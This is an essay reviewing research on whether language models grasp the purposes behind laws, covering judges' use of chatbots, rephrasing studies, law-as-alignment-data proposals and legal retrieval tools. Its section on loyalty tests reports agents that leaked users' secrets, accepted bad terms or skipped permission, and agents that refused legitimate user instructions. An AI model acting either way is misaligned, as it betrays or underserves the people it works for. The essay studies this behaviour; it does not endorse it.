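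In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue that experiments with chatbots have shown only that a machine can produce persuasive, law-like writing without doing any legal reasoning. But models learn from much more than legal opinions, including news reports about evictions, economists' studies of rent control and tenants' complaints, which all describe what laws do. If models had absorbed only the form of legal argument, they should also follow legal doctrine where it conflicts with ordinary opinion. Arbel found instead that the models' judgments about negligence, consent and contracts were closer to lay intuitions than to doctrine. This doesn't show that models know a law's effects, because the public can be wrong about those.

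Grimmelman and colleagues call the result "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive facade with nothing behind it. However, the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because the word "pattern" covers too much. One pattern is that restaurants admit guide dogs. Another is that a ban makes less sense where it doesn't serve its purpose, and anyone who had learned that and could apply it to unfamiliar rules would have much of what people mean by understanding. So it matters which patterns a model has learned. Sceptics have three kinds of evidence that these are shallow: models may have memorised the answers, their answers change when irrelevant wording changes, and their stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

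### Memorised answers

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on insurance cases that had been public since 2023, and couldn't rule out that the models had seen the cases in training. But memorisation normally raises a model's score, so it is a poor explanation for the study's bad results. It also can't explain why models took account of purpose in vignettes that went online after the models' training data ended.

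New questions don't remove the problem completely. A model that has never seen a particular case about a park ban may still have read hundreds of times that such bans protect quiet and safety. A test has to give the rule an unusual reason to show whether the model can do more than repeat the standard one.

### Answers that change with the wording

A reader who understands a case should give the same verdict when someone rephrases the question. The best evidence on whether models do this concerns the ordinary meaning of words, because some American judges have started asking chatbots about it.

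#### Judges who asked chatbots

Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered the work. Both said it was, though the court decided the case without ruling on the word. A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what "physically restrained" means. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber physically restrained anyone. The models' wording varied, but they consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Their answers suggest that the robber hadn't physically restrained the cashier, but the court applied the longer sentence.

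In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car because the majority thought there was insufficient evidence of danger to the dog. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought the danger was common knowledge, and noted that ChatGPT gave an unequivocal yes when he asked whether leaving a dog in a hot car was harmful. Grimmelman and colleagues point out that he was asking how the world works, not what a word means.

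Newsom argues that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. Judges can also publish their exact questions and the answers, whereas they rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Surveys cost far more than querying a model. Newsom cited a 2024 article by Arbel and David Hoffman, who asked an OpenAI model about a prenuptial agreement that depended on when someone filed for divorce. They asked which filing counts if one spouse files, withdraws the petition and files again years later. The model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Arbel and Hoffman present such results as a tool for judges, not a replacement.

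#### Rephrasing the question

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. They argue that the training data isn't a natural sample of how people use language, and that developers don't optimise chatbots to describe ordinary usage correctly. They also showed that extremely subtle changes to a question, which a judge might make by accident, can produce the opposite answer. They would rather a judge used a chatbot as a sparring partner, to raise arguments about meaning that the judge had overlooked.

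Grimmelman and colleagues compare a single query to a language model to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions. They add that even a perfectly repeatable answer could still measure the wrong thing, as would a rigorous survey that asked cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun.

Purushothama and colleagues tested rephrasing on a larger scale, with 138 short cases adapted from real insurance policies. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to car accessories, and a minor accident damages the GPS system in his car. The model has to decide whether Steve is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The researchers put each case to 15 models in nine wordings, asking whether the person was covered, whether the person was not covered, whether the model agreed with a statement, or which of two options was right.

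Fifteen models each judged 138 cases in nine wordings. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of model and case, the verdict changed with the wording. That figure overstates their inconsistency, because a single different answer out of nine counts as inconsistent, and one of the wordings was a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine wordings for only five cases, but in at least seven wordings for 125 cases. Even so, a lawyer could easily try several wordings and show the judge only the one that helped the client.

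The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each case. GPT-4 came closest. When it was asked a plain yes-or-no question, its answers explained 60% of the variation in the share of respondents who thought the person was covered (an R² of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect fit). With the cut-off that worked best in hindsight, its answers predicted the majority's view in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The larger instruction-tuned Llama model had an R² of 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. Three models gave the same yes-or-no verdict in all 138 cases, so an unchanging answer isn't a sign of understanding either.

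Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people may come from the questions. In one case, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint isn't water. However, GPT-4 was asked about how people understand "internal source", and a bath in the house is one.

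#### What defenders reply

In another critical study, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions, and found that answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article defending the use of models, objects that Choi measured how widely the answers spread, while what matters to the parties is how often the verdict flipped. This objection doesn't apply to Purushothama and colleagues, who did count verdicts. The article's better reply is that legal actors can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it. For example, a judge who asks a question in nine ways and gets a five-to-four split knows not to rely on the answer.

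Human judges also misjudge ordinary meaning. Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions drawn from decided cases, and concluded that models can track public consensus at least as well as courts. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time. That error rate is a good reason not to treat the model's answer as final, but it doesn't justify preferring a judge's intuition if the judge is wrong just as often.

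The 15 models are also dated, and most had little training after pretraining. Purushothama and colleagues chose them partly because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of training data. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still diverged from people's. Reasoning doesn't reliably fix these problems, however. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning. They gave the correct label less than 70% of the time, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers.

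Many models give different answers when a case is reworded, which is good evidence that they lack a stable interpretation of it. This is weaker evidence about whether they understand the policy behind rules, since deciding whether a GPS is an accessory doesn't require understanding why people buy insurance.

### Reasons that may not explain the answer

A model's explanation would be good evidence of understanding if it described how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the law the model had to apply.

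If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, they may well violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but there is no obvious connection to Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that really applies the article it names should change its verdict when the article changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open models with comparisons like this, using European human rights cases, US Supreme Court cases (where the task was to decide whether a case belonged to a given area of law) and confidentiality agreements.

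When the prompt told the models to name the governing law, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed with the law less often, in 30% to 77% of the court cases and 43% to 50% of the agreements. Some unchanged verdicts are correct, because two provisions can lead to the same verdict. But even among the agreements where the verdict should have changed, it did so in only 50% to 67%.

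The law had some influence on the models' verdicts. In one set of human rights cases, five models changed their verdicts 31% to 59% of the time when the legal article changed, compared with 14% to 23% of the time when the researchers only rephrased the question.

Ordinary mistakes could explain much of the shortfall. The models answered only 58% to 77% of the questions about agreements correctly. On a pair of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, a model's verdict changes if it gets both right or both wrong. If errors were independent, models this accurate would change their verdicts in 51% to 64% of pairs, close to the observed rate. So a model may have tried to apply the clause it named but applied it badly. The comparison also included only 12 such pairs per model.

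In a fourth test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answers at most 22% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a lawyer wouldn't need the name either if the surrounding passage contained enough to work out what the case decided.

People's stated reasons can mislead too. In the war crimes appeal, the federal judges avoided mentioning the sympathy that seemed to sway them. Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and the judges in 61% of theirs. Three judges wrote explanations that supported the opposite decision to the one they made. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make a model's stated reasons better evidence of what influenced it. Written reasons are still useful because a higher court can check whether they justify the decision, regardless of what caused it.

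### Prediction, reasoning and authority

Predicting a legal judgment means estimating what a court or the public will decide. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried this with the ban on vehicles in a park. They had ChatGPT estimate how many of the about 2,800 people in an earlier survey would say that bicycles, ambulances and other things are vehicles, and they found the results promising. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams designed their prompt to reproduce known results. The prompt might do worse on a word that nobody has surveyed. A model can also get the typical answer right but miss how much people disagree, as Patel and colleagues found when they studied judgments of what is reasonable.

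Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that a model can reason from policy. Most people would probably call an ambulance a vehicle, but whether the ban should keep one from reaching a jogger who has a heart attack depends on the ban's purpose. Good legal reasoning doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In the accident case, GPT-5's legally correct answers would have poorly predicted the federal judges' decisions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-5.4 reasons when it forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

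Authority is also separate from skill, since a law professor may predict rulings and analyse policy better than a trial judge, but only the judge's decision binds the parties. Pruss and Allen argue that even if models could accurately predict how ordinary readers would understand a law, that would not make it legitimate to let them settle what the law means. Chief Justice John Roberts once mused that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to find ordinary meaning. Pruss and Allen reply that polling people on whether a girl broke the ban by riding her bicycle into the playground would replace the court's judgment with the respondents' opinions, including their biases.

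They add that someone has to choose which context matters, and that no amount of data can replace that choice. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), two textualist justices disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Alito thought it relevant that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read the law as protecting them, but Justice Gorsuch did not.

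Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether a machine that copied legal reasoning perfectly could make law at all. One argument that it could not is that due process entitles a person to a hearing from another person, who must respond to the arguments in good faith. Another is that law depends on people who can recognise reasons and feel bound by them. Avery leaves the question open, because signatures, votes and published reasons may be enough to give a text authority no matter who or what drafted it.

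These arguments are about authority and show little about whether models understand policy. Authority doesn't require understanding, since some places settle tied elections by drawing lots. Newsom's proposal depends mainly on models predicting well, because he would treat a chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence among several. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky favours letting AI decide whole cases, and his position depends on all three claims being true.

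### A test both sides could accept

A fair test of reasoning from policy would hold a rule's text fixed, change its purpose or its effects, and check whether the model's verdicts change only where they should. For example, a town might ban watering gardens with tap water between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., but allow an inspector to waive the fine if the watering doesn't undermine the ban's purpose. A gardener waters at noon through a buried hose that loses nothing to evaporation.

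| What changes | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, from preventing evaporation to keeping up water pressure for fire hydrants | May the inspector waive the fine? | Yes becomes no |
| The effects: everyone now waters at 6 p.m., and the surge bursts pipes that leak more water than the ban saves | Should the town keep the ban as it is? | Yes becomes no |
| The same effects | Did the gardener break the ban? | Still yes |
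| Only the wording | Any of these questions | No change |

The inspector has the power to waive the fine, so lack of authority can't explain a refusal. Hydrant pressure is a less familiar reason for the ban than drought, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answer. A model that stopped finding violations once it learned about the burst pipes would have confused applying the ban with deciding whether the ban is a good idea.

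Sceptics could write the cases, defenders could choose the models, and lawyers could agree on the correct answers in advance. A model should get credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. Otherwise, a model that always answered yes would get half marks when the correct answers differ.

These cases state the effects, so they test whether a model can use them, not whether it could have predicted them. To test prediction, researchers could leave out the burst pipes, ask the model what the ban will do, and compare its forecast with the records of a real town that adopted a similar ban after the model's training data ended. Accurate forecasts would count against the premise that text can't teach a model what laws do, while poor ones would support it only if water engineers with the same information did better.

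## Structured records of law and policy as training data

If models learn too little from legal text about what laws are for, one remedy is to give them better data. The most detailed proposal of this kind is Law Informs Code, which Nay circulated in 2022 and published as a journal article in 2023. It describes law as a huge record of how people state goals they can't fully specify, and of how other people interpret those goals in situations nobody foresaw. It argues that AI systems could learn from both the stated goals and the interpretations.

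Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a legal AI company, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The 2023 article was about embedding law in AI models in general. Nay's shorter 2025 restatement, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, puts more emphasis on specialised legal and regulatory AI systems, which are closer to what such a company might sell.

### From contracts to public law

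The argument starts by comparing instructions to incomplete contracts. In an example from *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), each rewording of an instruction closes one gap but leaves another. A client asks an AI financial adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser chooses a very risky strategy, since a small chance of an enormous fortune raises her average wealth. The designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a minimum comfortable amount. The next version makes her rich on paper, but she can't sell the assets without wrecking their price.

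Contract law fills such gaps with standards, so Nay suggests that the client add "and serve as a fiduciary to me". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or investment adviser, must act for another person's benefit. The added phrase refers the adviser to the many cases in which American courts have judged the conduct of alleged fiduciaries.

Nay also argues that the usual trade-off between rules and standards is reversed for AI. A model would do most of the work of learning a standard once, in training, and could then apply it to any new case with little further work. This works only if the model learns the standard and not just its most typical answer, such as 24 hours for a landlord's notice.

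Fiduciary duty is the main example because a fiduciary has to put the client first, whereas each party to a contract may look after itself. Nay compares the duty's two parts to properties of an AI system, the duty of care to competence and the duty of loyalty to the faithful pursuit of human ends. Any gain that a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the client unless they agree otherwise, so a fiduciary who wants a share has to disclose the opportunity and ask. An AI agent could learn from this rule to disclose conflicts of interest before acting on them.

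An agent that is perfectly loyal to its client can still harm other people. Nay's adviser could enrich its client by betting against certain shares and then causing a plane crash that lowers their price. The last step of the proposal therefore uses public law, the statutes and regulations that bind everybody, as a source of information about what AI systems should not do. Nay describes this information as values attached to actions in particular situations. For example, a ban on using a phone while driving attaches a negative value to that action in that situation, and suggests that legislators thought the danger outweighed the convenience.

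Nay prefers law to ethical theory as the main source of such values. Philosophers don't agree on a theory, and they have no institution that can settle their disputes and no accepted procedure for updating the answer. Law has courts and legislatures to settle disputes and update the rules. Companies also have a selfish reason to deploy AI that understands the law, since they may be liable for its violations.

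Telling a model to be a fiduciary doesn't settle whose interests it will serve in practice. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duties on the developer rather than the model, because the developer can change an assistant's behaviour, memory and persona while users have no way to check why. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. A company could therefore secretly instruct an agent to work against the person it is supposed to help. Better training data wouldn't fix this, because a model that understands loyalty can still be instructed to serve someone else.

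### What legal text leaves out

In a statute, legislators set out what people must do, often without explaining why. The purpose may be in a preamble, a committee report or a minister's speech, or it may not be recorded at all. The alternatives they rejected are in old drafts and failed amendments. If a council considered letting buses into a park and decided against it, the ordinance won't show that.

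Amendments cause a different problem, because old and new versions of a law both stay in circulation, and it is hard to match each version to the cases that applied it. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, wanted to separate sentences in which a German court interpreted a statute from those that merely repeated its wording. This proved impractical because the wording in force at the time of each decision isn't yet available at scale.

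It is just as hard to tell from an opinion's text whether it has legal authority. A dissent looks much like a majority opinion, and an overruled case looks like one that still stands. Caputo notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that in 1993 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion case, as an example of a fixed point that limits which legal theories are acceptable. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Decades of opinions that rely on it are still in the archives, and a model has to work out from other documents that they no longer state the law.

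A law's effects are usually recorded separately from the law itself, in accident statistics, official evaluations or news reports. A large model may well have read all of these. The main reason to use structured data is therefore that it would put related facts together and label what each one is, though it would also add some facts the model has never seen.

### A record for a speed limit

*Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*, Nay's 2022 forum post about the proposal, gives the example of the driver who keeps to a 60-mile-per-hour limit and reaches the hospital too late. The table shows this example as an illustrative structured record, in which the statute, the court case and all the details are fictional.

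| Field | Illustrative entry | Where to look for such information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "No person shall drive faster than 60 miles per hour on a rural highway." Replaced a limit of 70 in 2015. | Current and past statutes |
| Purpose | To reduce deaths and serious injuries in crashes | Committee report |
| Trade-off | Journeys take longer. Legislators rejected a limit of 50 because of the cost to rural businesses. | Impact assessment, debates, failed amendments |
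| Exception | Emergency vehicles on a call. The statute doesn't mention private drivers, but the state's courts accept necessity as a defence. | Statute and case law |
| Application A | A driver takes a passenger with a heart attack to hospital at 75 on an empty road. The nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away. | Court judgment |
| Outcome A | The passenger lives, and the court acquits the driver. | Court judgment |
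| Application B | Another driver in the same position keeps to 60. | Perhaps nowhere |
| Outcome B | The passenger dies. | Hospital records |

The last two rows show a weakness of court data. Driver B broke no law, so there was nothing to prosecute and no judge wrote about the case. A collection of judgments would contain only driver A's case. Harm caused by obeying a badly fitting rule rarely reaches a court in this form, so whoever compiles the record would have to look for it elsewhere.

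Developers could train or test a model by hiding one field of a record and asking the model to fill it in. If the purpose is hidden, the model has to infer it from the other fields, which is the third level of policy understanding. Developers could also change the purpose. For example, if the speed limit existed to save fuel, the empty road would no longer help driver A's case, but the heart attack still would.

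Even the text field can be interpreted in more than one way. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce speed limits. When the experimenters ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets varied significantly. A programmer has to decide, for instance, whether someone who speeds, slows down and speeds again has committed one offence or two.

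### The data that exist

Raw legal text is plentiful. Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte open collection released by Peter Henderson and colleagues in 2022, includes court opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records. It has many examples of the law being applied, but no one has linked each provision to its purpose and effects. Nay wrote in early 2023 that training on legal text had made models only slightly better at legal tasks, but those models were far weaker than today's.

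Legislative histories, such as committee reports and debates, are the obvious place to look for purposes and rejected amendments, but legislators contradict one another in them. Official impact assessments are closer to the record above, because the good ones compare several options and estimate who gains and who loses. But officials write them before the law takes effect and often work for the department that wants it, so the effects they list are forecasts, often by an interested party. Bill summaries are short and easy to match to bills, but they describe what a bill would do and leave out the arguments about it. Many of the bills also never become law.

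Annotated judgments come closest to recording reasons, but annotation takes an expert's time, so the collections are small. Ringe labelled sentences from 28 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court by how the court supported its reading of a statute. The labels follow four traditional methods, which argue from the meaning of the words, the provision's fit with other provisions, the legislature's intent, and the provision's objective purpose.

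The right label for a sentence can depend on what the court is trying to show. In one sentence, the court quotes a section of the electoral law under which a member of parliament loses the seat after a "redetermination" of the result. The court is working out what "electoral act" means in another section, so the sentence is an argument from how the provisions fit together. Read alone, it looks like an argument about the meaning of "redetermination".

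Ringe asked four models to reproduce the labels in seven yes-or-no tasks, which included recognising each of the four methods. Average F1 scores across the tasks ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, depending on the model and the prompt.

| Method of interpretation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the words | 82.9 |
| Objective purpose | 70.9 |
| Intention of the legislature | 70.2 |
| Fit with other provisions | 58.4 |

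A program that always answered yes would score 40 on each of these, so the models clearly had some ability to identify these arguments. They often missed arguments from purpose that the court had built up over several sentences, and they tended to see an argument from wording wherever the German word for "wording" appeared. Models like these could draft the purpose field of a record, but a lawyer would need to check it. The test sets were small, and one doctoral researcher wrote all the labels, so there is no measure of how often a second lawyer would have agreed.

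### Two early experiments

Nay tested parts of the proposal in January 2023 with OpenAI models that are now obsolete. Both experiments are interesting mainly as history.

| | Fiduciary duty | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Just over 500 court opinions | 485 pairs of a bill and a company |
| Question | Did the court view this action positively or negatively? | Is this bill relevant to this company? |
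| Always giving the commonest answer | About 50% | 70.9% |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | 78% | 75.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 52.2% |
| curie (2020) | 27% | Not tested |

For the fiduciary experiment, Nay began with more than 18,000 American opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. The model text-davinci-003 then rewrote each opinion as a series of steps, each with a situation, an action and a "legal reward", meaning the court's view of that action. The model also reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions in which it lacked confidence. In the test, models had to predict the reward from the situation and the action.

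One of the opinions concerned M&T Bank's employee retirement plan. In one step, which had a negative reward, the plan had failed to use its bargaining power to get the cheapest class of fund shares, and the bank left members in more expensive funds with identical management.

The 78% probably overstates the model's ability. The model that scored highest had also written the labels, which may account for some of its lead over text-davinci-002. Some labels may also reflect accusations instead of findings, because a judge who lets a lawsuit go ahead often just assumes that the allegations are true. In the M&T example, three of the six steps begin with what the plaintiffs allege, and all three have negative rewards. The wording of the descriptions also gives the answer away, since it is easy to guess how a court views a bank that "failed to monitor" its funds. Nay called the results provisional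 and had paralegals checking the data.

Models could also answer "unsure", which was always wrong in this test. A model that often gave that answer could easily score below 50%, which may explain Curie's 27%.

These structured records contain verdicts but not the policy behind them. A model trained on them might learn that courts dislike expensive funds without learning that the duty exists because employees can't easily supervise the people who invest their pensions.

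In the lobbying experiment, Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave models a bill's official title, summary and subjects, along with a company's description of its business. The better model, text-davinci-003, judged relevance correctly for only about 20 more of the 485 pairs than it would have by always answering "not relevant". It also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors, and in one case it found a bill relevant to a drug company without working out what the company would want to do about it. The bill would have made the government negotiate the prices of drugs covered by Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and the model's letter on the company's behalf warmly supported it. The letter asked for changes in the company's favour, such as counting research costs when setting prices, only after Nay told the model that companies generally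 dislike regulation and want to maximise profits.

### Newer tests of loyalty

More recent research has moved from testing whether models recognise a breach of duty to testing whether they commit one. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user. A program checked the record of each negotiation. To succeed, a model had to reach the right outcome, never accept terms below the user's limit, ask permission when required, and keep the user's secrets. The other side's offers followed fixed rules, which made the loss from a leaked secret measurable. A simple scripted negotiator got 70% of the available gain, but it got nothing above the user's minimum when Liu added one sentence revealing that minimum.

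The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of the negotiations, while the scripted negotiator, which Liu wrote knowing how the test worked, succeeded in 92%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty. Liu turned reasoning off or set it low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 frontier models. Those that leaked less of their user's information tended to refuse more of the user's legitimate instructions, and none did well on both measures.

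Neither test repeats Nay's experiment, and the models and tasks are too different to compare scores. But both tests are relevant to Nay's proposal, which hopes that a model that has learned what fiduciaries do will behave like one. Liu tried prompting with explicit instructions and a guard written in code on one model, and neither raised its success rate substantially.

### Law as a source of values

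Nay concedes that law reflects power as well as values, but argues that it is still the most legitimate summary of a society's values that a computer could use. Unlike people who answer a survey about ethics, legislators risk their jobs if they misjudge public opinion. Citizens can also try to change a law they dislike, which they can't do with a philosophy that a company has chosen for its model.

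This is a good argument against letting developers choose the values themselves, but a weaker one for the claim that law accurately reflects what society values. Interest groups have the most influence over legislation that voters don't follow closely, which is most of it. Some legal sources are also appalling. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Caputo uses the opinion to discuss the danger of reasoning from broad principles such as the public welfare. A model that treated every Supreme Court opinion as evidence of what society values would learn from this one too. Nay proposes weighting legal sources differently to allow for historical injustice, but whoever sets the weights needs a view about justice that doesn't come from the law.

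Nay warns that if AI systems start to influence legislation, the law will no longer be an independent record of what people want. Nay would therefore leave lawmaking to humans, though the lobbying experiment shows that it is hard to separate helping a lobbyist from acting as one.

#### Purposes that are fictions or compromises

Many laws have no single purpose, so a record with only one field for purpose can misrepresent them. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis, and kept it long afterwards largely because it seemed to save lives. Legislators may also vote for the same bill for opposite reasons, or give a respectable reason for a favour to a local industry.

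Caputo argues that judging and alignment have the same structure, since judges and models both extend patterns from past decisions to new cases and need a further guide when several extensions are plausible. One such guide is Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree about a case without agreeing on the deeper reason. Two people may both accept the acquittal of the driver with the dying passenger, one because a life matters more than a speed limit and the other because the road was empty and nobody was in danger. Relying on such agreements would let people with different values contribute to alignment without first settling which values are right.

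Sunstein's idea is a reason to record outcomes first and list several purposes, each with a source and a date, rather than leave purposes out. As Caputo says, cases alone don't show which similarities matter, and general rules mean little without cases. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* provides both a rule for defamation of private people and the facts that made Gertz a private figure. Caputo would have AI systems draft rules along with examples, and ask people to respond to both.

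#### Labels and the theories behind them

Whoever fills in the fields has to decide what counts as a purpose. Ringe's labels follow the German jurist Karl Larenz, who separated the objective purpose of a provision from what the legislature intended. An American purposivist would probably put much of the evidence for both in the same category. Ringe also left out the part of Larenz's definition under which one official's opinion doesn't show what the legislature intended. Including it would have meant judging whether the court had interpreted the law properly, and the labels were meant only to record what the court did. The choice is sensible, but a model trained on the labels would learn it as if it were a fact about law. Having several people label the same cases, and keeping their disagreements, would at least make such choices visible.

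#### Other countries and unwritten knowledge

A reader of Nay's forum post also pointed out that laws conflict across cultures. An AI system aligned with Islamic law might offend people who live under secular Western law, and Americans and Chinese people might each dislike a system aligned with the other country's law. The reader suggested looking for principles that legal systems share, which might be easier to find in contract law than in family law, and Nay agreed that the idea was worth researching. The later restatement still covers only American law and assumes that the law comes from a democracy. A field for jurisdiction would let a model follow German law in Germany without endorsing it elsewhere, but it wouldn't settle whose values the model should use when no particular country's law applies.

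The other problem is that people with a great deal of common sense wrote this law for one another. Law also tends to deal with matters on which people's interests conflict, and may be silent about values so obvious that nobody disputes them. Nay answered that models can learn about the world from other text and learn legal reasoning from legal data. That is reasonable, but it makes law a supplement to the rest of a model's training. Another reader similarly described the proposal as a source of useful data for ordinary alignment research, and Nay called the description "spot on".

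Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Nay and Daniel Gervais as conceding, in a 2023 *Science* article, that legal understanding in AI "will never handle" the edge cases that need a human court.

### Whether the structure itself helps

These objections matter little if records teach a model no more than the documents they come from. Nay's two experiments, Ringe's experiment and Liu's all tested existing models and trained none. They therefore didn't compare a model trained on structured policy data with one trained on the same amount of raw legal text, and they provide no direct evidence that the structure is worth the lawyers' time.

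A comparison would need at least three copies of one model. One would train on raw documents, another on records made from them, and a third on the same records with the purposes shuffled, so that a speed limit might be paired with the purpose of a fishing quota. If the third did as well as the second, the format of the records would explain their improvement over the first, rather than the policy content. One of Nay's readers suggested a suitable test: hold back from training every decision on some topic, or every decision after a certain date, and then test the model on them.

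"The same amount" could also mean the same number of words or the same set of laws. A 200-word record may condense 50 pages of reports and judgments, so a model trained on records covers far more laws than one trained on the same number of words of raw text. If both models cover the same laws, the one given raw text trains on many times more words. Records could therefore work better than raw text in the first comparison but worse in the second, and a developer with plenty of computing power but few lawyers would care mostly about the second.

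## Adding retrieval and formal logic to the model

Developers can also help a model while it answers, without changing its training. They can have it look up the law first, or have it translate the law into a program that a computer runs. Both methods can make answers more accurate where the law is clear, and the second has recently produced perfect scores on a set of tax returns. They do much less to help the model understand the policy behind a rule, because neither supplies the reasons for the rule unless someone puts those reasons in.

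### Looking up the law

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and the model answers from the results. For example, if a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system searches for documents about the case and the model takes the date from them.

1. The system turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for documents with similar numbers.
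2. It picks the closest matches, which should include the opinion in *Brown*.
3. It adds their text to the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer and links to the documents it used.

LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested its tool, Lexis+ AI, and two tools from its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool.

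The advertisement was true in a narrow sense, since the links led to real documents, but those documents didn't always support the answers. When a user asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. In another answer, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws. The test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but Lexis+ AI linked to a different case that only described the test and that no court has overturned.

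Both mistakes arise because similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority. Two states may use nearly the same words for different rules, and an exception can be worded much like the general rule it overrides. Even with the right exception in the prompt, a model may follow the general rule because its training data contained far more text about that rule. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because a lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

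Those products date from early 2024. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two companies' newer tools for comparing laws across all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a 200-page survey that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile.

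| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard retrieval with a general model | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context, which may have hurt its score. When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI named 21 states that weren't in the Department's survey, and it was wrong about 20 of them. Some of the statutes it cited allow deductions for unpaid child support, not for overpaid food stamps.

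### Following a statute's structure

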